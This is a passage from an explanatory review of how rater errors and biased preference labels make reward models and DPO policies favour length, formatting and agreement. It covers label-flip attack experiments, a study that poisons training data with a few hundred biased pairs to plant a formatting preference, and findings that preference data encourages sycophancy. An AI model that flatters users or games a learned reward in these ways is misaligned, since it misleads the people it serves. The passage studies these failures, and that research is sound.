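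The new definition can violate the theorem's other condition instead. Suppose the shorter of two responses is better by 0.1, so careful judges choose it 52.5% of the time. Raters with s = 0.2 choose the longer one 58% of the time. That is the flip rate under the new definition, so the theorem no longer applies to this pair. The same is true of every pair in which the longer response is worse by less than 0.51.

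The theorem offers some protection on clear-cut pairs. If careful judges would all choose the short answer about password storage and 40% of raters wrongly pick the long one, the flip rate is still below one half. A symmetric loss works if the flip rates on the other pairs are also below one half and some available reward model ranks all the pairs correctly. The protection ends once most raters can't judge the substance and go by length instead.

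### Estimating a flip rate for every pair

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, write that existing robust methods for preference training mainly address random noise or shifts in the data. Xu and colleagues' method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), goes further by predicting a separate flip rate for each pair, so it seems well suited to correcting errors that depend on what the rater sees.

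FA-DPO trains two models in alternation. One is the policy, which implies a probability p that the recorded choice is what the rater truly preferred. The other is a logistic regression that predicts the flip rate ε from features of the pair. Both are trained to make the recorded choices probable, using the loss

−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

The features are the responses' length, how predictable their text is to the policy, and the implicit rewards the policy gives them. When the estimated ε is one half, the pair has no influence on the policy. When it is above one half, training pushes the policy towards the response labelled as rejected.

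Xu and colleagues prove that, if the flip rates are right, the method recovers the policy that clean labels would have produced. They also prove that, if the policy's preferences are right, it finds the flip rates quickly. Each proof assumes the other's conclusion, so together they don't show that the method can find both from the labels.

To test the method, the researchers flipped labels using another logistic model of the same kind, which gave each pair a flip probability. They started with random weights and adjusted them until the desired share of pairs had a probability of at least 0.8, then reversed the labels of those pairs. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. The first number in each cell is accuracy, the percentage of clean test pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks correctly. The second is the win rate against the model before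 preference training, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3. ROPO is a method whose loss mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 / 67.0 | 61.8 / 60.1 | 58.6 / 56.4 | 55.4 / 64.7 | 51.9 / 64.4 |
| cDPO | 67.2 / 66.7 | 62.6 / 67.8 | 59.0 / 66.1 | 56.7 / 66.6 | 53.9 / 67.1 |
| rDPO | 70.1 / 65.6 | 65.9 / 56.7 | 61.7 / 54.9 | 56.9 / 57.9 | 47.7 / 57.8 |
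| ROPO | 70.8 / 66.8 | 64.9 / 66.9 | 58.9 / 65.6 | 55.2 / 64.4 | 54.1 / 67.3 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 / 66.9 | 67.2 / 68.5 | 69.8 / 66.9 | 71.0 / 69.8 | 70.8 / 69.8 |

With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO ranks 70.8% of pairs correctly, while every other method in the table is close to chance. Its lead is similar on larger models. On Llama-3.1-8B at the same flip rate, FA-DPO has 78.9% accuracy and a 68.5% win rate, compared with 65.0% and 56.1% for DPO.

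Win rates for Pythia-1B do not closely follow accuracy. On UltraFeedback, DPO's accuracy falls steadily, but its win rate drops by more than ten points and then recovers most of the loss. ROPO has its best win rate with 40% of labels flipped, when its accuracy is only 54.1%. Smoothing loses 13 points of accuracy but none of its win rate. FA-DPO's lead over the runner-up at 40% is therefore 16.7 points in accuracy but only 2.6 in win rate.

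On HH_Golden, a dataset in which the chosen responses are much easier to tell from the rejected ones, the two measures diverge in the other direction. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO still ranks 93.5% of the test pairs correctly, but its win rate falls from 87.0% to 34.1%. FA-DPO's win rate stays at 88.9%. Accuracy measures how the policy ranks existing text, while the win rate depends on what the policy writes, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

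The simulation also suits FA-DPO unusually well. Every label is wrong in the region of feature space that crosses the threshold, and the simulation adds no errors elsewhere, so a method that can find this region only has to reverse its labels. Xu and colleagues handicapped their flip model by giving it only the length features in these runs, but the simulator drew on the same family of features. FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback is higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, perhaps because the rule behind the flips is easier to learn when it applies to more pairs.

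For the UltraFeedback runs with added flips, Xu and colleagues also removed pairs whose quality scores differed by 0.5 or less, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. This made the labels cleaner before the flips were added, but it also removed many of the close pairs, where a slight bias towards length does the most harm. The figures in the column without added flips come from the full training set, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

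The largest difference between this test and real length bias is that the flip model's features ignore which response is longer, which can make the bias worse. If the longer response wins a fraction q of the time and the estimated flip rate is ε, FA-DPO's loss is lowest at a preference of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), the same as for the unbiased correction. When the longer of two equally good responses wins 60% of the time, estimated flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30% raise the length bonus from 0.41 to 0.51, 0.69 and 1.10, respectively. Raising the estimated flip rate for pairs with very different lengths therefore strengthens the learned preference for the longer response, even when those pairs do contain more errors.

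Adding the signed difference in length to the features would let the flip model represent the right kind of error, but the model could not distinguish that error from a real preference for length using the recorded choices alone.

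## Why do reward models learn length and style so readily?

When raters' errors favour longer responses, length predicts the labels, so any model that fits the labels well will reward it. Neural networks also usually learn easily computed features before harder ones, and counting words is much easier than checking whether an answer is right. A reward model may therefore rely on length more than its labels justify, at least for part of its training.

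### Shortcuts and simple features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. A shortcut feature is a feature that such a rule relies on. In the paper's example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training images always had stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of the same kind but could only guess once the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned location instead of shape, and nothing in the training images showed that shape was what mattered.

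Length can be a shortcut feature in preference data, where the labels may also be wrong. Test pairs labelled by the same raters contain the same errors, so high test accuracy doesn't show that a reward model has learned to judge quality. Geirhos and colleagues write that even much larger datasets still contain plenty of shortcuts.

This doesn't explain why a network would learn the shortcut when a better rule is available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. It measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of that feature.

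In the most relevant experiment, each data point had 50 coordinates and belonged to one of two classes. One coordinate was easy to use because its sign gave the class for 90% of the points. The sign was uninformative for the rest, so the best rule based on that coordinate was right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 coordinates determined the class perfectly, but the classes alternated across seven bands of its values, so a rule based on it needed six boundaries.

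The networks scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers shuffled the easy coordinate's values between points, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks had learned nothing useful from the 49 perfect coordinates. Yet the same kinds of network reached 100% when trained without the easy coordinate, so neither their size nor the amount of data had held them back. The networks trained with the easy coordinate also classified 98% to 99.9% of the training points correctly, more than that coordinate alone allows, probably by memorising many of the points for which it was misleading.

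Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with larger image networks. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and both halves indicated the class. The networks ignored the vehicles, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

These are extreme results from artificial data and networks trained from scratch, so they show that a network can ignore a better feature, but not that a reward model will. The theory is also limited. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the bias and establishes it for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model.

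### Learning length first

A small example shows how this could happen in a reward model. Suppose every pair has one correct answer and one wrong one, the longer answer is correct in 70% of pairs, and careful judges choose the correct answer 90% of the time. As in the earlier examples, raters go by length alone with probability s = 0.2, and otherwise they judge carefully. They choose the correct answer in 86% of pairs and the longer one in 73%, so correctness predicts the labels better than length does.

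Let the reward model predict the gap between A and B as

Δ = aL + cK.

L is +1 if A is longer and −1 if it is shorter, and K is +1 if A is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Both a and c start at zero. To make correctness hard to read, suppose the network's internal signal for it is a tenth as strong as its signal for length. The gradient on the weight for correctness is then a tenth as large, and each change in that weight moves the reward a tenth as far, so c grows 100 times more slowly than it would with a full-strength signal. The table shows training on the Bradley–Terry loss with unlimited data and a step size of 1.

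| Training steps | Length bonus a | Correctness bonus c | Longer wrong answer's reward minus shorter correct answer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 800 | 0.74 | 1.16 | −0.42 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 1.69 | −0.94 |
| Careful judges' labels, no limit | 0 | 2.20 | −2.20 |

For about the first 400 steps, the model gives a longer wrong answer a higher reward than a shorter correct one. The length bonus peaks at about 0.96 and then falls to 0.75. The temporary excess of about 0.2 arises because longer answers are more often correct, so length stands in for correctness until the model learns to read correctness itself. The remaining 0.75 comes entirely from the raters' errors, and no amount of further training removes it. (It is larger than the 0.41 calculated earlier for equally good responses because this model has to use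 one bonus for all pairs. It averages a bonus of 0.25 where the longer answer is correct with one of 1.25 where it is wrong.)

### Gradient starvation

The model in the example eventually learns correctness, but it may not if the easy feature already explains almost all the labels. Ordinary training weights each pair by 1 minus the probability that the model gives the recorded choice. This weight is 0.5 at the start, when the model is undecided, but only 0.05 once the model predicts the choice with 95% confidence. If the model reaches this confidence by using length, learning about correctness would reduce its loss on that pair only slightly.

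*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory for networks trained with cross-entropy losses, which include the Bradley–Terry loss. It proves that when two features interact in a network that behaves almost linearly, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

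The paper also gives a two-dimensional example. When two classes of points overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network used both axes and learned a curved boundary. After a small shift separated the classes by a narrow gap, a network trained on them used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not bring back the curved boundary.

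A short calculation shows how strong the effect might be for length. Suppose length predicts a share p of the labels and the model has learned it as well as it can. Pairs on which length is right then contribute 1 − p each, and pairs on which it is wrong contribute p each. If correctness always agrees with the labels, the total gradient for learning it is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). The total was ½ at the start, so the share that remains is

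4p(1 − p).

When length predicts 73% of the labels, 79% of the gradient for correctness remains. A cue that predicts 95% of the labels leaves 19%, and one that predicts 99% leaves 4%. Length alone is therefore unlikely to starve the gradient for correctness in a typical human preference dataset. The larger problem is that the model learns length much faster than correctness.

Several style features together might predict the labels much better than length does, especially when the chosen and rejected responses come from different language models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines such pairs for direct preference optimisation. For pairs of Qwen and Gemma models, the difference in length is a trivial shortcut to predicting the labels. In other pairs, features such as bold text and heading marks make the two models' responses easy to tell apart. A network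 can then predict most of the labels by recognising which model wrote each response, and the gradient for learning harder features becomes small.

### Random flips and patterned errors

Simplicity bias gives some protection against random errors. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites work showing that networks can fit a training set with any share of corrupted labels. But random flips share no pattern, so a network has to memorise each one separately, usually late in training. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes one reason for this in deep linear networks, where each layer's output is a linear function of its input. These networks learn the strongest correlations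 between inputs and labels first, and random flips produce only weak ones.

Errors that favour length all favour the longer response, so a network can fit them early with a single rule. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) compared uniform label errors with errors that depend on an image's features. At the same overall error rate, networks fitted the training labels more closely when the errors depended on features. On handwritten digits labelled with these feature-dependent errors, test accuracy began to fall very early in training.

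This difference matters for early stopping, which ends training before a network has memorised much. Early stopping can work well when errors are random, but not always. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tested a rule that stops training when a measure of the network's complexity peaks. The errors did not depend on the individual image, and the rule worked at low noise levels but failed at high ones. With length errors, stopping early can be the wrong choice. In the worked example, a model stopped after 100 steps has already learned the raters' bias but very little about correctness.

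Another common method is to drop the examples with the highest loss. It relies on what *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls the small-loss hypothesis, that examples whose loss stays low are probably labelled correctly. The hypothesis has some support for uniform errors. In an experiment on photographs in *ProSelfLC* (2022), the loss on correctly labelled images fell steadily during ordinary training, while the loss on mislabelled images fell only later.

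Length errors can reverse the result. In the worked example, raters choose the wrong answer in 14% of pairs. Suppose a developer knows this and, after 100 steps, drops the 14% of pairs with the highest loss. In every dropped pair, the rater chose the shorter answer, and 60% of those choices were correct. All the pairs in which the rater chose a longer, wrong answer remain, because the model already scores the longer answer higher and their loss is low. The share of pairs in which the rater chose the longer answer rises from 73% to 85%.

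If the developer waits until step 800, the same filter removes exactly the pairs in which the rater chose the wrong answer, because by then the model has learned enough about correctness for those pairs to have the highest loss. But this model has only two parameters, so it can't memorise anything. A large network trained for that long might have memorised many of the errors, which would give them a low loss too.

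### Causal confusion in simulated robots

The clearest experiments on how reward models learn the wrong feature come from robotics, where researchers can write down the true reward and compare it with the learned one. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

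The researchers recorded 324 attempts at each task by an expert controller with varying amounts of random action mixed in. They compared every attempt with every other, which gave 52,326 pairs, and labelled each pair by the true reward. They trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these labels, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
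|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Although the labels contained no errors, the learned rewards went wrong, largely because the networks picked up patterns that correlated with success in the recordings but did not hold more generally. In the reaching task, fast joint movement correlated with a slightly higher reward, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it at speeds the recordings hardly covered. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the network rewarded moving it further in that direction, even past the person's mouth. In both tasks, the learned reward gave the poor policy a higher score than the good one.

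Tien and colleagues call irrelevant inputs distractor features. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in step with the number of distractors they removed. Removing inputs didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the network needed. Length poses the same difficulty in reward modelling. A developer can't simply remove it from the network's input, and the extra text in a longer response sometimes contains information the user needs.

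The researchers also added labelling errors. One simulated rater chose by the Bradley–Terry model, so it erred mainly on close pairs and mislabelled just under 3% of all pairs. The learned reward was at least as accurate on test pairs as one trained without errors, but the resulting policy performed far worse. With these errors, adding more pairs did not help and seems to have made the results worse, possibly because all the pairs reused the same few hundred recordings. None of the simulated raters was biased towards an irrelevant feature, so the experiments don't test directional errors, but they do show that a reward model can depend on the wrong feature without them.

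A larger reward network did not reliably help. In the reaching task with the most data, performance first rose with network size, then fell below that of the smallest network. In the scratching task, it did help to add an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. The network could have computed this from the positions and forces it already received, but it had not learned to.

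### Does a larger language model weaken the shortcut?

This result suggests an objection to applying simplicity bias to language reward models. Developers usually start from a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text, which may already have an internal signal for whether an answer is correct. Correctness would then be easier to detect than it was for the networks that Shah and colleagues trained from scratch, and a larger pretrained model should have a stronger signal.

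The worked example partly supports this. If the correctness signal is half as strong as the length signal, instead of a tenth as strong, the model begins to prefer short correct answers to long wrong ones after about 15 steps instead of 400, and its length bonus peaks at 0.78 instead of 0.96. But the bonus still settles at 0.75 because the raters' labels have not changed. A better pretrained model can remove most of the excess reliance on length, but not the reliance that the labels support.

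There is little direct evidence on language reward models. The most informative study, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The answer with more net votes counted as preferred. The study tracked accuracy on two groups of test pairs, one in which voters preferred the longer answer and one in which they preferred the shorter. Accuracy on the first group was already 82% very early in training and stayed about the same. Accuracy on the second started at 57% and rose slowly.

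We would expect this from a model that learns length first and something harder later. But a model that relied on length alone would have scored 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so these models were already using other information at the earliest measurement.

Wang and colleagues also report that the models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the votes did, and that this correlation tended to fall with more data and larger models. They conclude that the models at first relied too much on style. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because it uses only which answer a model scores higher, not by how much. In the worked example, raters choose the longer answer 73% of the time. A model that can use only length predicts best by always choosing the longer answer. After long training, the model in the example chooses it only 70% of the time, so its choices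 correlate with length less than the raters' do, but it still has a length bonus of 0.75.

Their other results do suggest that model size and data help. Larger models and more training improved detection of planted factual errors and well-written but off-topic answers. On questions with verifiable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on every test set during training, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none. When choosing the best of 256 responses, the 72-billion-parameter model picked shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model did.

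In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same human preference dataset and tested them on the RM-Bench benchmark. On its hard pairs, where surface features are a less reliable guide to quality, the smaller model scored 41.3%, worse than guessing, and the larger one 49.8%. On the easy pairs, both scored about 91%. These results fit the idea that smaller models depend more on shortcuts, but they come from only two models, and the larger one was also trained with a higher limit on text length.

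In the same paper, Liu and colleagues rewrote chosen responses to neutralise their formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping their content, and measured how much the reward model's scores changed. They then gave pairs with large changes less weight in training. When they measured the changes once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on hard pairs fell to 38.5%. When they kept updating the measurements during training, it rose to 50.0%. So the pairs on which a model depends on surface features seem to change as it learns, although they acknowledge that they have not fully explored how this relates to model size.

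Model size alone doesn't determine which features a reward model will reward. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, can favour short wrong answers instead. A larger model might also learn the raters' errors more precisely. If raters rely on length mainly when a question is technical, a model that recognises technical questions can reward length most on those questions. None of these studies adds length errors of a known size to the labels and tracks the resulting length bonus during training at several model sizes, so they can't show how much of a large model's remaining preference for length comes from its labels.

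## How much of the bias measured in reward models comes from annotators?

Nobody has measured how much of the bias in real reward models comes from human error. Preference labels can create a bias. In one experiment, deleting the formatted responses from the training data removed almost all of a reward model's preference for formatting, but the labels came from GPT-4 rather than human annotators. The best-known attempt to trace biases to human choices also used a dataset in which another reward model had made most of the choices.

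The evidence varies in strength. Correlations show which features are more common in chosen responses. Controlled rewrites show whether a reward model responds to a feature when little else changes. Only experiments that change the training data can show that the labels cause a bias, and even those experiments don't show that the labels are wrong.

### Correlations in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for features that predict which response a person will choose. They sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or less assertive. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen,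 with the others held constant.

The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.24. But a response with five advantages of that size would win 77% of the time.

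Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of whether raters preferred it. Sharma and colleagues took this as evidence that preference data encourages sycophancy, meaning responses that seek the user's approval in unwanted ways. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being preferred. The regression can't distinguish a preference for agreement itself from a preference for something GPT-4 had not tagged, and it doesn't account for whether the user was right.

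Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) added that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The Community Alignment dataset was designed to capture diverse values and comes from annotators in five countries.

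| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, raters favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, so some of their apparent preference for flattery was probably a preference for correct answers. Chatbot Arena users, however, favoured agreement most on invalid moral claims, which looks more like a preference for flattery. But they were usually comparing two different chatbots, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways.

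*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is usually cited for the finding that length correlates with the labels in preference datasets. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to formatting and recorded who had labelled each dataset. In each cell below, the first number is for chosen responses and the second is for rejected ones.

| Dataset | Annotator | Average words | With a list | With bold text |
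|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human users | 192 / 160 | 38.8% / 31.7% | 7.6% / 4.5% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 34.5% / 27.9% | 3.2% / 2.6% |
| RLHFlow | Mixture | 167 / 140 | 15.0% / 10.8% | 2.4% / 1.7% |

Chosen responses were longer and more often formatted in every dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically prefers these features more strongly than people do, but the table supports this only in part. GPT-4 judged the datasets with both the largest and the smallest difference in length. Chosen responses were 36% longer than rejected ones in AlpacaEval and 13% longer in UltraFeedback, compared with 20% in Chatbot Arena, where people were the judges.

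Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's difference is smaller because its instructions made GPT-4 score qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately before the scores were averaged. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses. AlpacaEval compares many chatbots with GPT-4, and a stronger chatbot may write answers that are both better and more heavily formatted. A fair comparison of human and AI annotators would require both to judge the same pairs.

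### Rewriting responses twice

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people in this way. They studied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

To test how a feature such as length affects a reward model's score, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites rather than using the original, because a language model that lengthens a text may also fix its grammar or change its tone, and the reward model might be responding to those changes. GPT-4o produced both texts, so the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel, provided that they are similar in both directions.

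For each feature they made 100 such pairs. The questions about structure, jargon and length came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy they generated questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used mostly human-written questions about language research. They calculated two measures:

- Skew is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher.
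- Miscalibration is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of human judges prefer different versions.

Three people judged each pair. For four of the features, the judges were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, who had to explain each choice in writing. For vagueness, three of the researchers judged the pairs because the questions required specialist knowledge.

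Four reward models with between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. They favoured the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The difference was clearest for length, where the models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and the human majority did in only 33.7%. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the models didn't favour jargon overall, but they didn't avoid it as people did.

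Some of the 39.4% comes from the human votes themselves. The paper counts a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, and reports average agreement of 71.9% for length. That means only about 16% of the length votes were unanimous, when three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time. (Votes for a tie may account for some of the shortfall.)

If every judge independently chose the longer version with probability 39%, the majority would choose it 34% of the time, close to the actual figure. Two panels of three such judges would disagree on 45% of pairs. A second human panel might therefore have scored no better than the reward models, which makes miscalibration on length hard to interpret. The skew is more informative because, even with only 89 usable pairs, the 95% confidence interval for how often the human majority prefers the longer version is about 24%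 to 44%, well below the models' 60.1%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the difference in a feature correlated with which version was preferred. Across the five features, the average correlation on the rewritten pairs was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's, but the opposite signs matter more than the ratio. A reward model always picks the same winner for a given pair, however small the difference in score. This exaggerates weak preferences, but it is much less likely to turn an average dislike of a feature into a liking for it.

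The researchers also calculated a third correlation, the only one that describes the training data, between the features and the labels in 2,500 training pairs. The paper shows it only in a plot. It was positive for structure and jargon. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, it was about the same as the correlation for people on the rewritten pairs. So length seems to have had little or no positive correlation with the training labels overall, yet the models favoured it. A simple preference for length across all the labels doesn't explain this, though the average could hide opposite patterns in different parts of the dataset.

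### Who chose the "human" preferences?

In training pairs where only one response was structured, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. Where only one response used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as choices by human annotators and suggest that the reward models learned to rely on these patterns.

Most of the choices were not human. All four reward models were trained on a dataset that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, assembled from public sources. Their own breakdown of the first version lists the annotators:

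| Source | Pairs | How the chosen response was decided |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Scores from the reward model ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule applied to labels that the paper lists as human |

The preference labels came from ArmoRM for 73% of the pairs and from human ratings of helpfulness for about 9%. The four reward models used a later version of the dataset, from which Liu and colleagues had removed about 5,000 Magpie pairs because their prompts overlapped with a benchmark. This lowered ArmoRM's share to about 71%. If the 2,500 pairs were a random sample, the 65.5% mostly describes ArmoRM's labels.

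ArmoRM may not have favoured structure for its own sake. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in whether the response had list formatting, and it chose the list 50.5% of the time. Half the Magpie pairs are mathematics problems, where a solution set out in numbered steps may often be more complete, so ArmoRM might have been rewarding the steps rather than the numbering.

The WildGuardMix rule could produce a skew without anyone judging structure. For a harmless prompt, the rule labels an answer as chosen over a refusal, and answers to prompts like "How to make a cake?" tend to contain lists. For a harmful prompt, it labels the refusal as chosen, and refusals usually have no list. Even if every label is correct, the labels link structure to being chosen when the prompt is harmless and to being rejected when it is harmful.

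Liu and colleagues found a different problem with ArmoRM, which often gave higher scores to responses from an 8-billion-parameter model than to those from 70-billion-parameter models in the same family. They attributed this to a possible bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores when selecting pairs. This would be an annotator error in the broad sense, but the annotator was a reward model. Human errors could have influenced its choices through its training data, but nobody can estimate their effect from the Skywork labels.

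### Adding and removing biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether labels can create a bias. They began with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback whose GPT-4 scores differed by more than 1, and deleted the samples that contained the format under study. They then added a few biased pairs, each made by removing the formatting from a response with a list or bold text and labelling the original as preferred. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the label rewarded only the formatting.

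They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-it, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, on different amounts of this data. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs that differed only in format. The bold and list results come from separate training runs.

| Biased pairs added | Preferred bold text | Preferred a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
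| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The added 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. They can have such a large effect because they all favour formatting, the responses in each pair differ in nothing else, and the rest of the dataset contains no opposing examples. Human errors are less consistent and occur in pairs that differ in many ways. The experiment therefore shows that a small number of labels can create a bias, but not that a similar number of human mistakes would.

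The percentages also measure how often the formatted version wins, not the size of its bonus. If a reward model learned the 65.5% preference for structure in the Skywork data as a constant bonus, the bonus would be 0.64. That is modest when two answers differ in other ways, but if they were otherwise identical, the structured one would win every time. A win rate of 89.5% on rewritten pairs is therefore not evidence that the model exaggerated the 65.5% preference in its training data.

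Another comparison in the paper is more informative about biases that arise without tampering. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs that still included formatted responses, it preferred bold text in 89% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. When they deleted every pair that contained either format, the figures fell to 49% and 52.5%. This removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model worse on a general benchmark, but a smaller dataset alone would be unlikely to bring both preferences so close to 50%.

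In this case, almost all the format bias came from the preference data and very little from the initial model. This is the strongest evidence that ordinary labels produce biases in reward models. However, the annotator was GPT-4, and some of its choices may have been right, since a list can make an answer easier to use.

The added biases also affected policy outputs. Zhang and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-it and kept the one scored highest by a reward model with both biases. As they sampled more responses, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

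They then trained a policy that had used bold text in 0.37% of its responses and lists in 27%. In each of three rounds, the biased reward model ranked the policy's new responses. Afterward, the policy used bold text in 26.9% of its responses and lists in 55.6%. These increases can't all come from the added pairs, because a similar policy that other researchers had trained with a different reward model, without this tampering, used bold text in 41.5% of its responses.

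### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the data in the opposite direction by taking Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. The chosen response stayed the same, so each new pair trained the reward model to prefer a response without the feature. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary Chatbot Arena examples.

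Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The changes for individual features, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, were much less even:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
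| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Nearly all the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the longer version less often, but their agreement with people hardly changed, perhaps because the human votes were so divided. For structure and sycophancy, the models were no more biased than people to begin with, so pushing them away from these features may have made them slightly worse.

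The results show that a few hundred labels can weaken a bias, but they don't show where the bias came from. Further training can weaken a preference whether the starting model already had it or the reward model learned it from the original labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't correct any of the original labels. To trace the bias to wrong labels, they would have had to find those labels, replace them, and retrain the reward model from the same starting point.

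### Why a reward model might be more biased than people

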